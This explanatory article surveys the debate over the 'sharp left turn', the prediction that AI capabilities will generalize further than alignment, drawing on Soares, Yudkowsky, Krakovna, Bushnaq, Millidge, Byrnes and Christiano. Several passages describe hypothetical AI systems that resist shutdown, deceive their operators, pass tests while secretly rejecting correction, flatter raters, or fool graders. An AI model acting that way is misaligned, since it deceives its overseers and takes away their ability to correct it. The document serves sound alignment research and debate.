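# The sharp left turn: the prediction that AI capabilities will generalize further than alignment

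## What does the sharp left turn claim say?

The sharp left turn is a predicted transition in AI development in which a system's abilities begin to work well far outside its training, while the good conduct its developers trained into it fails to carry over. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) named the prediction in mid-2022. He expected the outcome to be catastrophic because the system would be capable enough to threaten the whole world and nobody would be able to direct it.

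AI safety researchers have argued over the prediction ever since. Some think it describes the central difficulty of their field, while others think it rests on a bad analogy. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* recounts that by 2026 some had come to see the smoothness of AI progress as a reason for calm. Part of the disagreement comes from people using the phrase for different predictions.

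### The basic terms

Modern AI systems are neural networks, which use enormous sets of numbers to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A training procedure, usually some form of gradient descent, sets these numbers automatically. It runs the network on many examples, scores the outputs, and adjusts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have raised the score. Developers choose the examples and the scoring, but they have to find out afterwards what the network computes internally and how it will act on inputs unlike the examples.

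Capability is how well a system can do a task, whatever it is trying to achieve. A chess program that could beat any grandmaster is equally capable at chess whether it plays to win or loses on purpose.

Alignment is how far a system pursues what its developers intended and stays within the limits they set. Singh (2026), in *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?*, stresses that an aligned system does what people mean, which may differ from what they literally ask for. Suppose a programmer asks an AI assistant to make a failing software test pass. The assistant can repair the fault or delete the test. Either way the programmer no longer sees a failure, but they wanted the fault repaired.

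Capability and alignment are separate quantities, and measurements of current systems support this. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026; a POMDP is a mathematical model of acting on incomplete information) compares 14 AI models on a shopping task that all of them do almost equally well, yet their alignment scores differ almost threefold. On two other sets of tasks, where the models' abilities do vary, 39% of the variation in alignment between models is independent of capability, although for one of the two sets the result narrowly misses the usual threshold of statistical significance. Alignment on a shopping task is a much less serious matter than the one that worries Soares, but the result does show that a capability score cannot replace an alignment score.

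A property generalizes when a model keeps it in situations unlike those it was trained on. A model that learned to add two-digit numbers and can also add ten-digit numbers has generalized a skill. Conduct can generalize too, as when a chatbot that learned in English to refuse help with forging passports also refuses in Swahili. The sharp left turn claim is a comparison between the generalization of skills and the generalization of conduct.

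A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it later encounters. For example, a driving system trained in California faces a distribution shift when it first drives in snow.

### Where the claim comes from

MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky stated the underlying idea in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* in June 2022. The piece is a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with at least the breadth of human ability, will kill everyone. Item 21 ends with what he calls the central result: "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." He argues that the world corrects false beliefs but does not correct wrong goals in the same way.

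Item 22 states the same conclusion with a weaker condition, that capabilities "start to generalize at all". Yudkowsky does not remark on the difference, but it matters a great deal for testing the claim. Today's systems may not yet meet the condition in item 21, in which case their behavior would be little evidence about that version, whereas any model that has applied a skill in a field it wasn't trained on is already relevant to the version in item 22.

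Several neighboring items contain points that also come up in discussions of the sharp left turn. In item 11, Yudkowsky argues that far generalization is unavoidable. An AI that could do something decisive, such as build nanotechnology, would have to succeed without a million failed attempts at the real thing, so both its skill and its alignment must generalize well beyond the cheap and safe environment it trained in. In item 12, he counts higher intelligence as a drastic distribution shift in its own right, because a more able system has options that a less able one never had. A system can therefore leave its training distribution without anyone moving it to a new environment. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the debate, reads the argument similarly. In Byrnes (2025), *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, he describes the knowledge and inventions that humans accumulated as a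 "massive self-generated distribution shift". Yudkowsky brings up speed only in item 15, and more tentatively. He writes that fast capability gains "seem likely", and that they may almost simultaneously break many of the conditions that alignment had depended on.

Soares turned the idea into a forecast in a post titled "A central AI alignment problem: capabilities generalization, and the sharp left turn". He took the post from a longer draft with help from his colleague Rob Bensinger, and told readers that he wasn't happy with it but thought it was better than nothing. This may partly explain why people later had trouble agreeing on what it meant.

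He forecasts that at some point a team will build an AI that generalizes well enough, and far enough from its training, to master fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology. It will be so good at them that it threatens the entire world more or less by itself. It probably won't need training for its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without generations of natural selection for rocket engineering. At the same time, its alignment will turn out to have been shallow.

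Soares's own summary separates the claim into two assertions. The first is a prediction that AI capabilities will at some point generalize very well. The second is a conditional claim that alignment will not keep up once they do. Someone who accepts the second but doubts that any AI will ever generalize that well would see little to fear from it. It is also possible to expect extremely general AI within a few years and reject the second assertion, and most of the published disagreement takes this form.

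### The OpenMind story

Soares illustrates the claim with a fictional company, OpenMind, which trains its AI in many video games and simulated worlds. The early results are excellent. The system learns to pursue objectives its operators describe in plain English, and the staff conclude that the people at MIRI were worrying about nothing.

OpenMind's staff then train the AI for safety. In some of the games, certain characters have the authority to remove it from play, and the staff train it to let them, which is meant to make it accept being shut down. In Minecraft, they train it not to strip the landscape for materials, so that it will learn to have a low impact on its surroundings. They also train it on moral dilemmas, such as whether to poison an operator's opponent in given circumstances. It learns to give the right answers as readily as it learns anything else, and all of OpenMind's measures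 look good.

In Soares's scenario, the system's abilities then spread to new fields. The company's staff had trained the system not to persuade itself that bad situations were unlikely, and this habit carries over. They had also trained it to allow shutdown, and that habit had looked equally reliable, but now the system starts trying to avoid shutdown and deceives its operators where that is useful. Soares argues that the habits differ because clear thinking about risks helps with almost any goal, whereas submitting to shutdown gets in the way of almost any goal.

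The story illustrates the claim but is not evidence for it. It shows what failure would look like from inside a company, where honest tests would produce a run of genuine successes and the results would give no warning.

The claim also leaves open whether the system was ever aligned before the turn. Soares writes that the turn will reveal alignment to be shallow, but in the same post he also writes that the gain in capability is liable to break alignment properties the system already has. In *Threat Model Literature Review* (2022), a survey of published accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe, Kenton, Shah and other members of DeepMind's safety team interpret him in the first sense. On their reading, training never set the system's goal and only constrained a weak system in ways that looked as if it had. If they are right, a good enough inspection before the turn could in principle find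 the problem, whereas it would find nothing wrong if the gain in capability breaks real alignment. They also criticize Soares for offering little direct argument and relying heavily on a comparison with human evolution.

Soares has a demanding standard of alignment in mind, which he illustrates with the strawberry problem, a puzzle borrowed from Yudkowsky. The task is to get an AI to put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to the level of cells, and then do nothing else. Copying a strawberry cell by cell would take a very capable AI. If the AI does this rather than something else, its makers are able to direct it. If it then stops, either it is corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off, or it understands very exactly what people mean by doing nothing. OpenMind's tests touched on direction and stopping, but only at a level of capability where failure was harmless.

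### The claim in numbered parts

A forecast told as a story is hard to dispute point by point. Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, broke it into separate claims on 12 August 2022. The same day saw the publication of *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, in which eight members of that team recorded, without their names, where they agreed and disagreed with Yudkowsky's list. The breakdown has three main claims and two optional ones:

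- Claim 1: capabilities generalize far. Some AI system performs impressively and goes on performing well in new domains, although nobody optimized or tuned it for them.
- Claim 1a (optional): capabilities in different domains all generalize at the same time.
- Claim 1b (optional): they do so in a discrete phase transition, as water freezes, and not continuously.
- Claim 2: alignment techniques that worked earlier fail during this transition, so that people would need techniques of a different kind.
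- Claim 3: people cannot intervene to prevent the transition or to align the system while it happens.

Far generalization is essential to the danger because nobody is going to train an AI directly to disempower humanity. An AI that can do that must have put the ability together from skills it learned for other purposes. Claim 3 can come true if people fail to notice the transition, either because it is too fast or because they are not paying attention. It can also come true if they notice but still make too little progress on alignment in the time they have.

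The scenario does not depend on the optional claims, though they make it more dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues suggest how each version might come about. For claim 1, their main suggestion is that a system starts to learn outside the training procedure, much as human culture accumulates knowledge faster than genes can. For instance, it might keep notes for itself and build on them. Its knowledge would then grow without developers adjusting the system, and an alignment scheme that worked while the notes were limited might stop working once they passed some critical point.

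For claim 1b they propose a bottleneck. A system improves steadily at many skills, but most of them are of limited use until it acquires one more. Their example is situational awareness, the system's understanding of its own place in the world and of how its training and deployment work. Once it can plan using that understanding, abilities it already had become much more effective. Its behavior could change abruptly even though nearly all of its skills had been improving at an ordinary pace.

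The argument depends most on claim 2. Without it, the argument would describe AI becoming very capable, perhaps too quickly for comfort, while the known alignment methods still worked. Claim 2 is also a strong claim, since it requires that the old methods be the wrong kind of thing for the new system, so that more data or more careful testing could not fix them. To support it, the breakdown refers back to items 22 and 23 of Yudkowsky's list, where he holds that alignment has no simple core for training to find and that accepting correction conflicts with goal-directed reasoning.

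In a later comment on the post, Krakovna still stood by the breakdown and compared it with the threat model that DeepMind's safety team had agreed on in the autumn of 2022. That model includes claims 1 and 3 but not the strong form of claim 2. It also leaves out both optional claims, so capabilities need not generalize everywhere at once or in a jump. She thought the model probably needed a weaker version of claim 2, in which alignment techniques fail on more powerful systems in some way, for example because tools for inspecting a network's internals miss its deceptive reasoning. She expected most such failures to have some cause other than the techniques being fundamentally inadequate.

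A researcher who doesn't believe in the sharp left turn can still expect capable, misaligned AI that people fail to stop in time. Believing in the sharp left turn also means expecting that the methods that work on today's systems will need to be replaced rather than improved.

### What Soares does not claim

Soares's claim is about intelligence general enough to be dangerous, however it arises. People often confuse the sharp left turn with recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one still. Singh reports that when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, in September 2026, he warned of superintelligence arising in this way. Soares allows that self-improvement is one way to take a sharp left turn, but says in a note to his post that it is not what he is talking about. He points out that humans outstrip the other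 animals even though they lack the understanding and control of their own minds that they would need to rewrite them. The absence of self-improving AI would therefore not be evidence against his claim, and its arrival would not by itself prove him right.

In another note, Soares expects systems before the turn to improve on various alignment measures, and he expects this to create a false sense of security. His example is a language model that answers moral questions as well as it answers any others. That shows the model knows what people approve of, which is a capability like any other knowledge, but it doesn't show that the model will act on what it knows. Yudkowsky adds, in item 13 of his list, that only a fairly capable system can deliberately behave well to fool its developers, so tests on weaker systems would miss this problem. Good test results are therefore weak evidence against the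 forecast. Soares conceded that this was inconvenient, and he anticipated the charge that nothing could refute him.

He also does not claim that alignment is impossible. He describes it as a normal scientific problem, of a difficulty that humanity has overcome before, and attributes his pessimism to how few people were working on what he considers the hard part. He predicts failure by default, if nobody finds a way either to keep a system aligned through the turn or to align it afterwards. If a very general AI ended up aligned because of a new technique built for the purpose, Soares could fairly say that his prediction about the default had not been tested. He would be wrong if one ended up aligned with only the kind of training that OpenMind used.

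There is no date in the forecast, and no measurable threshold for how far beyond training is far enough.

### One phrase, several predictions

Soares used the term in more than one way. In a follow-up published on 12 July 2022, *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, he wrote that the turn "comes when your system slides into the 'AGI' capabilities well". The well is his metaphor for the pull that he thinks draws many kinds of training toward the same general skills. In the same sentence, he lists the failure of alignment to generalize as a further fact about the turn, so the term here refers only to the change in capabilities.

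Quintin Pope, one of the best-known critics of the idea, uses the phrase in this narrower sense. His *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) argues against the claim that training will end up "creating some 'inner thing' which is not SGD" and which gains capabilities much faster than training can add them. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method.) Alignment is not part of that claim, so someone who agreed with Pope completely would no longer expect a sudden jump in ability, but could still believe that alignment generalizes worse than capability does.

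The glossary of the AI Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* entry instead defines the term as a scenario in which capabilities spread across many domains while "the alignment properties that held at earlier stages fail to generalize". Despite the word "sharp", the entry doesn't require this to happen quickly or abruptly, so a divergence over ten years would qualify.

*Sharp Left Turn: a more important problem*, a retrospective review of Soares's post, argues that the term refers to a particular mechanism, in which training rewards a network for pursuing goals more coherently but does nothing to ensure that the more coherent network keeps the goals of the less coherent one it replaces. The review says the term is "not a simple observation that we’ve seen capabilities generalise more than alignment". The reviewer had been surprised, over the previous year, by how many people in the field had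 read the post without realizing that it described a mechanism.

Different meanings of "sharp left turn" call for different evidence. Steady capability curves are evidence against the jump that Pope has in mind, but not against the glossary's scenario. A laboratory result in which a skill transfers to a new task and good conduct does not would fit the glossary's scenario, but the reviewer would want to know whether the network's goals had changed in the way the mechanism requires. Soares's warning requires both that capabilities generalize far and that alignment does not follow, so a leap in ability by a system that stayed aligned would not be the disaster he was trying to describe.

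## Why might capabilities generalize further than alignment, or the reverse?

Soares expects an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations where its good behavior does not. His reasons concern what training can teach a network and what continues to correct the network afterwards. His critics start from the everyday observation that people find it much easier to recognize a good result than to produce one.

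When either side says an AI "wants" or "values" something, they mean only that it tends to choose actions that bring that thing about, across a range of circumstances. None of the arguments depends on the AI having feelings.

### The capabilities well and its free parameter

Soares compares general capability to an attractor well. An attractor is a state that a system reaches from many different starting points, as a marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl ends up at the bottom. A network that learns to write software and one that learns to plan deliveries both do better if they keep track of evidence and test a plan before committing to it, so very different kinds of training push toward the same habits of accurate and useful thinking. Soares believes that a simple logical structure underlies these habits, much as a few laws of arithmetic cover countless facts about combining and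 sharing apples, and also apply to things nobody has counted yet.

The pull toward accurate thinking leaves open what the system is optimizing for, which Soares calls a free parameter. Careful reasoning helps an AI whether its goal is to cure malaria or to make as many copies of itself as possible. Soares sees no comparably strong pull on an AI's goals toward what its developers want.

Let a system's action in situation *s* be *f*(*s*, *c*, *g*), where *c* is its skill and *g* is its goal, and let *L* be the training loss, where lower is better. If two goals, *g*₁ and *g*₂, lead to the same action in every training situation, then *L*(*c*, *g*₁) = *L*(*c*, *g*₂), and a procedure that uses only the loss cannot distinguish the goal the developers meant from the other one. In the OpenMind story, a system that accepts human authority and a system that has only learned to leave the game when certain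 characters ask will look identical as long as they play games.

Ambiguity in the training data can't fully explain why capabilities would generalize further than alignment, because it affects beliefs as well as goals. A network that has seen only white swans gets the same loss whether it has learned that all swans are white or that most of them are. Since skill depends on beliefs, any asymmetry between skill and goals must have another source.

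Capabilities might generalize further than alignment because neural network training tends to favor simple solutions. If a few principles are enough for general competence, while a description of what people value would be very long, training will find competence first. Another possible reason is that when a system meets something new, "reality hits back" at wrong predictions, as Yudkowsky puts it in item 21 of his list. A system that expects only white swans will eventually meet a black one, and the error can interfere with whatever it is trying to do. A wrong goal doesn't cause this kind of trouble, because a system that competently pursues the wrong thing gets it and so succeeds by its own standards.

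Soares expects the gain in capability to break existing alignment as well as outpace it. A plan that works in a difficult field has to anticipate obstacles, including people who want to stop or change the plan. He regards a trained willingness to accept shutdown as a patch over the resulting incentive to avoid being stopped. As the system reasons better, he expects it to discard that willingness, much as a society discards its old addition mistakes as it gets better at arithmetic.

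### Repairing skills and repairing values

Lucius Bushnaq, who studies what networks compute internally (interpretability), gave a more concrete version in August 2026 in *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, though he doesn't claim it is original. He starts from the premise that developers never know a training environment as well as they think, because the labels contain mistakes, the software has bugs, and the system can find strategies nobody thought of.

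Developers can make many such mistakes and still get a more capable network. Bushnaq's explanation is that general ability lowers almost any loss. If developers want a network to memorize weather records but accidentally train it on the Spanish Wikipedia, it will be bad at weather records, but it may well gain knowledge and get better at reasoning. If a video game turns out to be far harder than they expected because the network can send only a tiny instruction in each frame, the network may learn the game slowly and still get better at staying coherent over a long stretch of play. Even a network that raises its score by fooling the grader has to become more capable to do it.

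Alignment is harder to train for than capabilities. Chatbot developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they rate highly. The ratings are a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. If raters slightly prefer agreeable answers to sincere ones, the model learns to be agreeable, and more training of the same kind will not make it sincere.

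Bushnaq also thinks that a truly aligned system would probably not get the best score. It might spend some of its effort wondering whether it should be solving ten million calculus problems at all, or it might give a rater an unwelcome answer. A system with a stranger motive that let it concentrate fully on calculus would then score slightly higher, and training would select it. Besides struggling to tell good candidates from bad ones, the developers would be using a score that favors the wrong candidate, even on the tasks it was designed for.

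The size of this effect is hard to know, and he offers no measurement. A kind mathematician can do calculus without thinking about kindness, and a network might similarly not use its values when they have no bearing on the task. Developers can also score conduct, not just correct answers. The point about ratings is more secure because it requires only that raters make systematic mistakes.

His second mechanism operates after training, and he illustrates it with logarithms. Suppose that, by accident, nearly all the answers to logarithm problems in a network's training data began with the digit 2. The network learns a sound general method, which it needs for the remaining digits, but it also learns a strong bias toward answers that start with 2. Later it has to use a logarithm while modeling a suspension bridge in a storm. The result is inconsistent with its other figures, or the code that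 depends on it does not compile, or the model of the bridge is plainly bad. Without any help from a trainer, the network finds the error and repeats the calculation, this time ignoring the bias.

Now suppose the developers train a network to be nice and to value niceness, but the data has a comparable flaw, in that flattering the rater sometimes scores better than being nice. The network comes to value things that seem nice, and also to value making people psychologically dependent on it when it can. If it later notices this about itself, it may dislike the flattery and suppress it. But it may also decide that it dislikes being nice, or combine the two into some trait that nobody foresaw. Whatever it does will depend on the values it has at that moment, including the flawed ones, because there is no external failure, like a bridge collapsing, to show that those values are wrong.

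The logarithm example works because there are several outside checks on the answer, which many skills lack. Byrnes points out that software can check a formal proof perfectly, but nothing comparable exists for macroeconomics, military strategy or running a business. He mentions reports that models trained on problems with known answers got better at new scientific and technical problems but slightly worse at poetry. We should therefore expect AI systems to correct their mistakes faster in some skills than in others, and fastest where experiments are easy to run. This offers limited reassurance, since experiments are possible in physics and bioengineering, two of the fields on Soares's list.

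People, as well as reality, can correct a model. They can score bad conduct and train against it, and if they do this thoroughly, conduct gets the same sort of correction as skill. This works only for conduct that people check and are able to judge. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* says that current models still do nothing fundamentally beyond human oversight, although transcripts can be so long that people want an AI's help in reading them. If so, the asymmetry that Bushnaq describes would be weakest today and would grow as people become less able to judge what models do.

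### The case that alignment generalizes further

Byrnes takes the opposite case mainly from Quintin Pope and from Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who argued in 2024 that alignment probably generalizes further than capabilities. Millidge's argument starts with how RLHF works. Human raters cannot rate as many answers as training requires, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the ratings. The main network, the policy, then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Millidge had come across a passing remark in a paper on RLHF that the reward model usually generalizes better than the policy. If this is true of judgment in general, an AI entering an unfamiliar field will be able to tell good outcomes from bad ones before it can bring either about.

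He finds support for this in the way developers build reward models. They often add a small component to a large language model, in some cases a single layer that computes a weighted sum of what the large model has already computed. This component works reasonably well even though developers put little effort into it compared with the large model, which would be surprising if human preferences were hard to learn.

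Millidge thinks human values are easy to learn because people write about them constantly. A model that learns to predict human text has to learn what people find cruel or fair, just as it has to learn grammar. A reader of Byrnes's review lists further sources, including court judgments, works of philosophy and millions of personal anecdotes with other people's reactions to them. Millidge also thinks current language models judge ethical situations about as well as people do. If so, a model would learn values largely as part of acquiring general knowledge, which casts doubt on the idea that a system becomes competent long before it learns what people want.

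The difference in cost between training and fine-tuning supports the same conclusion. Training GPT-3, an early large language model, cost millions of dollars, while fine-tuning it to summarize documents cost thousands. The model already knew most of what a good summary requires, so the developers only had to get it to apply that knowledge. If alignment similarly requires getting a model to use something it already represents, every gain in the model's knowledge gives developers a better representation to work with.

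Millidge also argues that judging is generally easier than producing. Checking a mathematical proof is usually much easier than finding one, and it is easier to tell whether an imagined future would be good than to work out how to reach it. Caution can also make up for uncertainty in judging, but it can't supply the knowledge needed to produce something, such as a bridge. An AI that is unsure whether an outcome is good can treat it as bad, and it will lose some opportunities but mostly stay out of trouble.

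His remaining evidence is about people. He argues that most human problems arise because people do not know what they want or cannot get it, and very few arise because someone mistakes a bad situation for a good one. Young children know what they want, even in situations new to them, years before they are good at getting it.

The comparison with children is weaker than the rest. A child who wants the whole cake judges cakes reliably, but by the child's own values. Alignment requires one agent to act on another's values, which is more like the problem of a parent who wants the child to share the cake.

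Byrnes restates the optimists' main point with an example that avoids this difficulty. He doesn't know how to make a super-plague, but he is firmly against making one. People can hold and communicate preferences about things that nobody can do yet. If developers can give an AI human preferences at all, those preferences may already cover actions well beyond its present abilities.

Byrnes also points readers to a list that Ramana Kumar compiled in 2022, with nine arguments for the asymmetry and seven against. Most are versions of the arguments above, and those in favor include human evolution and laboratory demonstrations of networks pursuing the wrong goal. One of the others is that companies will spend more on capability than on alignment, because capability sells and because data about the world cost less than data about what people prefer. This advantage would not depend on how networks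 learn, and a change in spending could reverse it.

Alignment might keep up with capabilities if developers can use an AI's abilities for supervision. Two AIs could debate a question in front of a human judge, or one AI could help a person find faults in another's work. Gains in capability would then improve supervision too. Overseers would also have some advantages over the system they oversee, since they can inspect its internals and test it in simulated situations. But the value of an AI's help depends on whether the person can recognize good help, and nobody has shown that exposing a deception is generally easier than devising one.

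### Knowing what people want and wanting it

Much of Millidge's evidence is about what AIs understand, so Soares's point about models that answer moral questions well applies to it. For the optimistic case to hold, that understanding must also control what the AI does.

RLHF does not guarantee that a policy will act on human values, even if the reward model represents them accurately. The reward model scores answers, and the policy learns whatever produced high scores. That might be concern for the user or a set of habits that raters happened to like, and we can't tell which from the reward model's accuracy. The same gap can exist within a single network, which may understand ethics very well while something else determines its actions.

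Developers could close the gap between what a system knows about human values and what it wants by building a planner that proposes actions and a judge that scores them. If the system always took the highest-scoring action, the knowledge behind the judge's scores would also determine what the system does. Millidge considers this trivial to arrange for a system that acts purely by explicit planning, but he says he does not fully understand how to instill values in systems that also act from trained habit.

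Even with such a design, the judge has to stay accurate when a planner searches for the plans it scores highest. Suppose, for illustration, that one plan in a million is a terrible plan that the judge mistakenly gives top marks. A person who tries the judge on a few hundred plans will probably never see such a mistake, but a planner that searches a billion plans will encounter about a thousand, and its final choice may well be one of them. The comparison with proofs also fails here, because a typical proof is easy to check, while the planner is in effect searching for false proofs that the checker accepts.

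Millidge acknowledges that a reward model can have weaknesses that the policy exploits when it optimizes without restraint, particularly when the policy is much larger than the reward model, as it typically is. The usual remedy is to keep the policy close to behavior that people have already seen. That helps, as does his rule of treating uncertain outcomes as bad, but both work by keeping the system out of unfamiliar situations, which an AI must encounter if it is to master new fields as Soares expects.

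What a model knows affects how hard it is to align. If a network already represents honesty, training has to connect that representation to the network's choices, which may take far fewer examples than teaching honesty from scratch. *Broadening the training set for alignment* suggests training on a wider range of decisions to make this connection more robust, such as whether to escape human control or how to use great power if the chance arises. It also warns that this could backfire if the training amounts to lying to a highly intelligent model.

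### Systems without a single goal

In real networks, the goal may not be a free parameter that could be set to anything. Perfect planning is computationally infeasible, and one objection on Kumar's list is that the systems people can actually build may have their skills and motives mixed together. Predictions about ideal planners might not apply to such systems. Humans are capable, but they care about many things at once, and few try to rearrange the world around one simple objective. Some useful software, such as a physics simulator, barely needs goals at all.

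This objection weakens some parts of the case more than others. Bushnaq's point about training losses does not require the system to have goals, since general ability helps under nearly any loss, even in a network that only predicts text. His point about self-repair requires a system that pursues a goal and can notice when it fails, but the goal can be as modest as making a program run. His example of flattery and niceness involves several desires in one system, which makes the result harder to predict because the system could resolve a conflict between them in more than one way.

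Soares's claim that capability will actively break alignment requires much stronger assumptions. A system resists shutdown for instrumental reasons only if it has preferences about what happens after its current task, and those preferences are strong enough to override its training to defer. A system that is only a loose collection of habits might not have such preferences. It could become much more capable while its good behavior became less reliable in unfamiliar situations, so that it was honest in some and careless in others, without any organized opposition to its developers. Capability would still have generalized further than alignment, but this would be less frightening, and the developers would have a better chance of catching it.

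A system with several goals might also have, as one of them, a preference for accepting correction.

### Can a preference for correction sustain itself?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, based an argument for optimism on this possibility. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, a post from December 2025, quotes the argument to dispute it. Kumar's list omits Christiano's argument, although it is the most direct reply to the claim that alignment has no attractor.

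An AI that cares about what its overseer wants, but is slightly mistaken about what that is, can still work out that the overseer would prefer it to have a more accurate understanding. It will therefore help people correct its mistakes and, if it designs a successor, try to make the successor more corrigible than itself. Developers would then not need to get human values exactly right, only close enough that the remaining errors would shrink. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than along a balance beam.

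If he is right, Bushnaq's flawed network could repair its values after all, by using its trainers' wishes as the outside check. Bushnaq anticipates this objection and replies that wanting to have the values one's trainers intended is itself a desire, and that the trainers have to instill it cleanly enough to outweigh the network's other desires.

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* focuses on whether people could find the errors in time. It uses the analogy of building a new kind of cargo ship with only a lake to test it in. The builders can find and fix leaks and drag on the lake, but the ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, which no lake test reproduces. They need a theory of waves and corrosion to predict how the sea will differ from the lake. Without one, they will run out of problems they can see long before they have fixed them all.

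Some alignment problems may appear only after an AI has helped with ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself, and thought hard about why it does what it does, which leaves developers with nothing to fix beforehand. Similarly, a person may have a desire that surfaces only once it becomes achievable, or may behave well by imagining a mentor's approval and then outgrow the mentor. A cooperative AI would report such problems if it knew about them, but it would be guessing about its own future much as the developers are. Current methods make this worse because the easiest way to remove a bad behavior is to train against examples of it, and once the behavior is gone, nobody can tell whether its cause is gone too.

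Developers might instead take the AI through the change slowly and correct it at every stage. The post replies that an AI above human level can simply pass the tests if it discovers that it no longer wants correction. The post estimates that failure is nearly certain, based on imagining many hidden flaws and judging how plausible each one is. It calls this method "epistemically tricky", and anyone who sets out to imagine flaws will find many.

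Christiano's argument identifies a pull on an AI's values toward what people want, which Soares says is missing. This pull lasts only as long as the AI still cares about its overseer's wishes and the overseer can recognize an improvement. A large change in the AI's abilities would make both conditions harder to meet.

### Generation, selection and accumulation

Byrnes tries to reconcile the two sides by asking how much a system learns without people. His example is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with paper and pens. They receive no new data but come out knowing more mathematics. He calls this autonomous learning, which means open-ended gain in knowledge and skill without new data or correction from outside. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess this way by playing against itself, with the rules determining who had won.

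He divides the process into three parts: generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and accumulating them so that later ideas can build on them. In a healthy science, researchers propose explanations, discard those that fail, and write improved textbooks, which the next generation starts from.

Selection can rely on new evidence from outside, such as a failed experiment. It can also rely on what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible, coherent and consistent with what is already known. Human mathematicians built their subject by discernment long before proof-checking software existed, and their discernment improved with practice even though nobody gave them the correct answers. This extends the argument from reality to fields where experiments are slow or impossible, since an AI with good discernment could still make progress there.

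Byrnes also disagrees with Pope on this point. Pope emphasizes how ideas get passed on. Humans transmit far more to one another than other animals do, and language models already take in human knowledge on a similar scale, so Pope sees no reason to expect another leap of that kind. Byrnes replies that this covers generation and transmission but leaves out the other two parts. Pope also suggests that an AI could progress rapidly by gathering new data very quickly, for instance in biology. Byrnes replies by comparing evidence to fuel, and discernment to the engine and steering wheel. He rejects measuring an AI's progress by counting its experiments, because some scientists have always learned far more than others from each measurement.

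In January 2025, Byrnes judged that publicly available models did not have all three parts to any significant degree. A model could notice in the middle of a task that an idea made no sense, but the correction applied only within the text it was working on and did not change its permanent knowledge, whereas a person can drop a false belief for good. His judgment was about how developers had set models up at the time, and he expected them to change this, possibly soon.

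Once a system runs the whole process by itself, each round gives it new concepts and options. The system thereby creates its own distribution shift, of the kind Byrnes sees in human history. Its capabilities carry over because the methods for finding out what is true work everywhere. The same scientific method worked for physics in the seventeenth century and for biotechnology in the twenty-first. But the system has no equivalent way to test whether a new option is good unless people provide one.

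Suppose an AI medical researcher discovers a treatment for chronic pain that works by making patients stop minding the pain. When the AI was learning to be helpful, nobody had to decide whether such a treatment helps patients. If people review the idea before it is acted on, they can decide, and the AI can learn from their decision. But an AI that reviews its own ideas will decide using whatever concept of "helpful" it has developed, and then base further work on that decision.

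Careful people reach opposite conclusions largely because they have different systems in mind. Millidge and Pope consider systems that receive human feedback throughout, where it is reasonable to expect alignment to keep up with capabilities. Soares and Yudkowsky consider a system that is learning on its own. The danger comes from letting the AI select which ideas to keep, rather than from letting it generate them. People can still do the selecting however many ideas an AI produces, and that is roughly how Byrnes saw people using language models when he wrote.

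### Whether people stay in the loop

Byrnes does not object to that arrangement, but he does not expect it to last. An AI that runs a company has to keep working out new things in new areas, and its owners lose most of the benefit if a person must understand and approve each one. He makes a similar point about plans to have AI do alignment research. He thinks people could stay in charge of selection if AI raised productivity by around 50%, but a tenfold gain would already require the kind of AI that the research was supposed to make safe.

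Having a person supervise the AI may not be enough either. If the AI has developed ideas that its supervisor does not understand, it has to explain them, and its choices about what to emphasize and which comparisons to draw can decide the supervisor's answer. A supervisor who approves proposals based on the AI's own account of them is no longer selecting in the sense that Byrnes's argument requires.

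An optimist can accept all this and still expect good motives to survive without supervision. An AI working on protein folding might use all its inventiveness on that problem and none on finding strange new ways to satisfy its own drives. Byrnes thinks this is possible, but he cites a counterargument Soares made in a debate with Holden Karnofsky, that original thinking requires a system to examine its own thinking, which leads it to reconsider its goals. Byrnes is not sure whether to believe this. He considers the step "neither fine-by-default nor doomed" and would want to know how the particular AI acquired its abilities.

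He also worries about AI that reliably does what people want. Governments allow and even fund research on dangerous viruses, and he thinks the risks of this research far exceed its benefits. An obedient AI would assist with it. An AI that talked officials out of it would be using judgment that did not come from their preferences, so the argument that human preferences generalize well would give no reason to trust that judgment.

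Developers could also try to find a concept such as human flourishing inside the network and make it the AI's explicit motive, which might work better than shaping behavior with rewards. The motive would have to last while the AI keeps developing new ideas without limit, including ideas about itself, and there is no precedent for this. Byrnes describes such plans only as "not completely certain to cause human extinction".

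Byrnes's last option, which he calls a cop-out, is to stop requiring that an AI keep the values its developers gave it. People are mostly content to entrust the future to children whose eventual opinions they cannot predict. Developers could similarly give an AI social and moral drives that resemble human ones, and accept whatever it came to want after learning and reflection. Byrnes does not think current training produces such an AI by default.

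## Does human evolution show such a divergence?

Soares's main evidence for the sharp left turn is human evolution. He compares natural selection to the training procedure and humans to the AI. He argues that human capabilities rose far beyond anything selection had directly rewarded, but that humans never came to aim at genetic fitness, which selection had rewarded throughout. Nobody in the debate has a second historical case of the whole pattern, so much of the argument is about whether human evolution is good evidence for the prediction.

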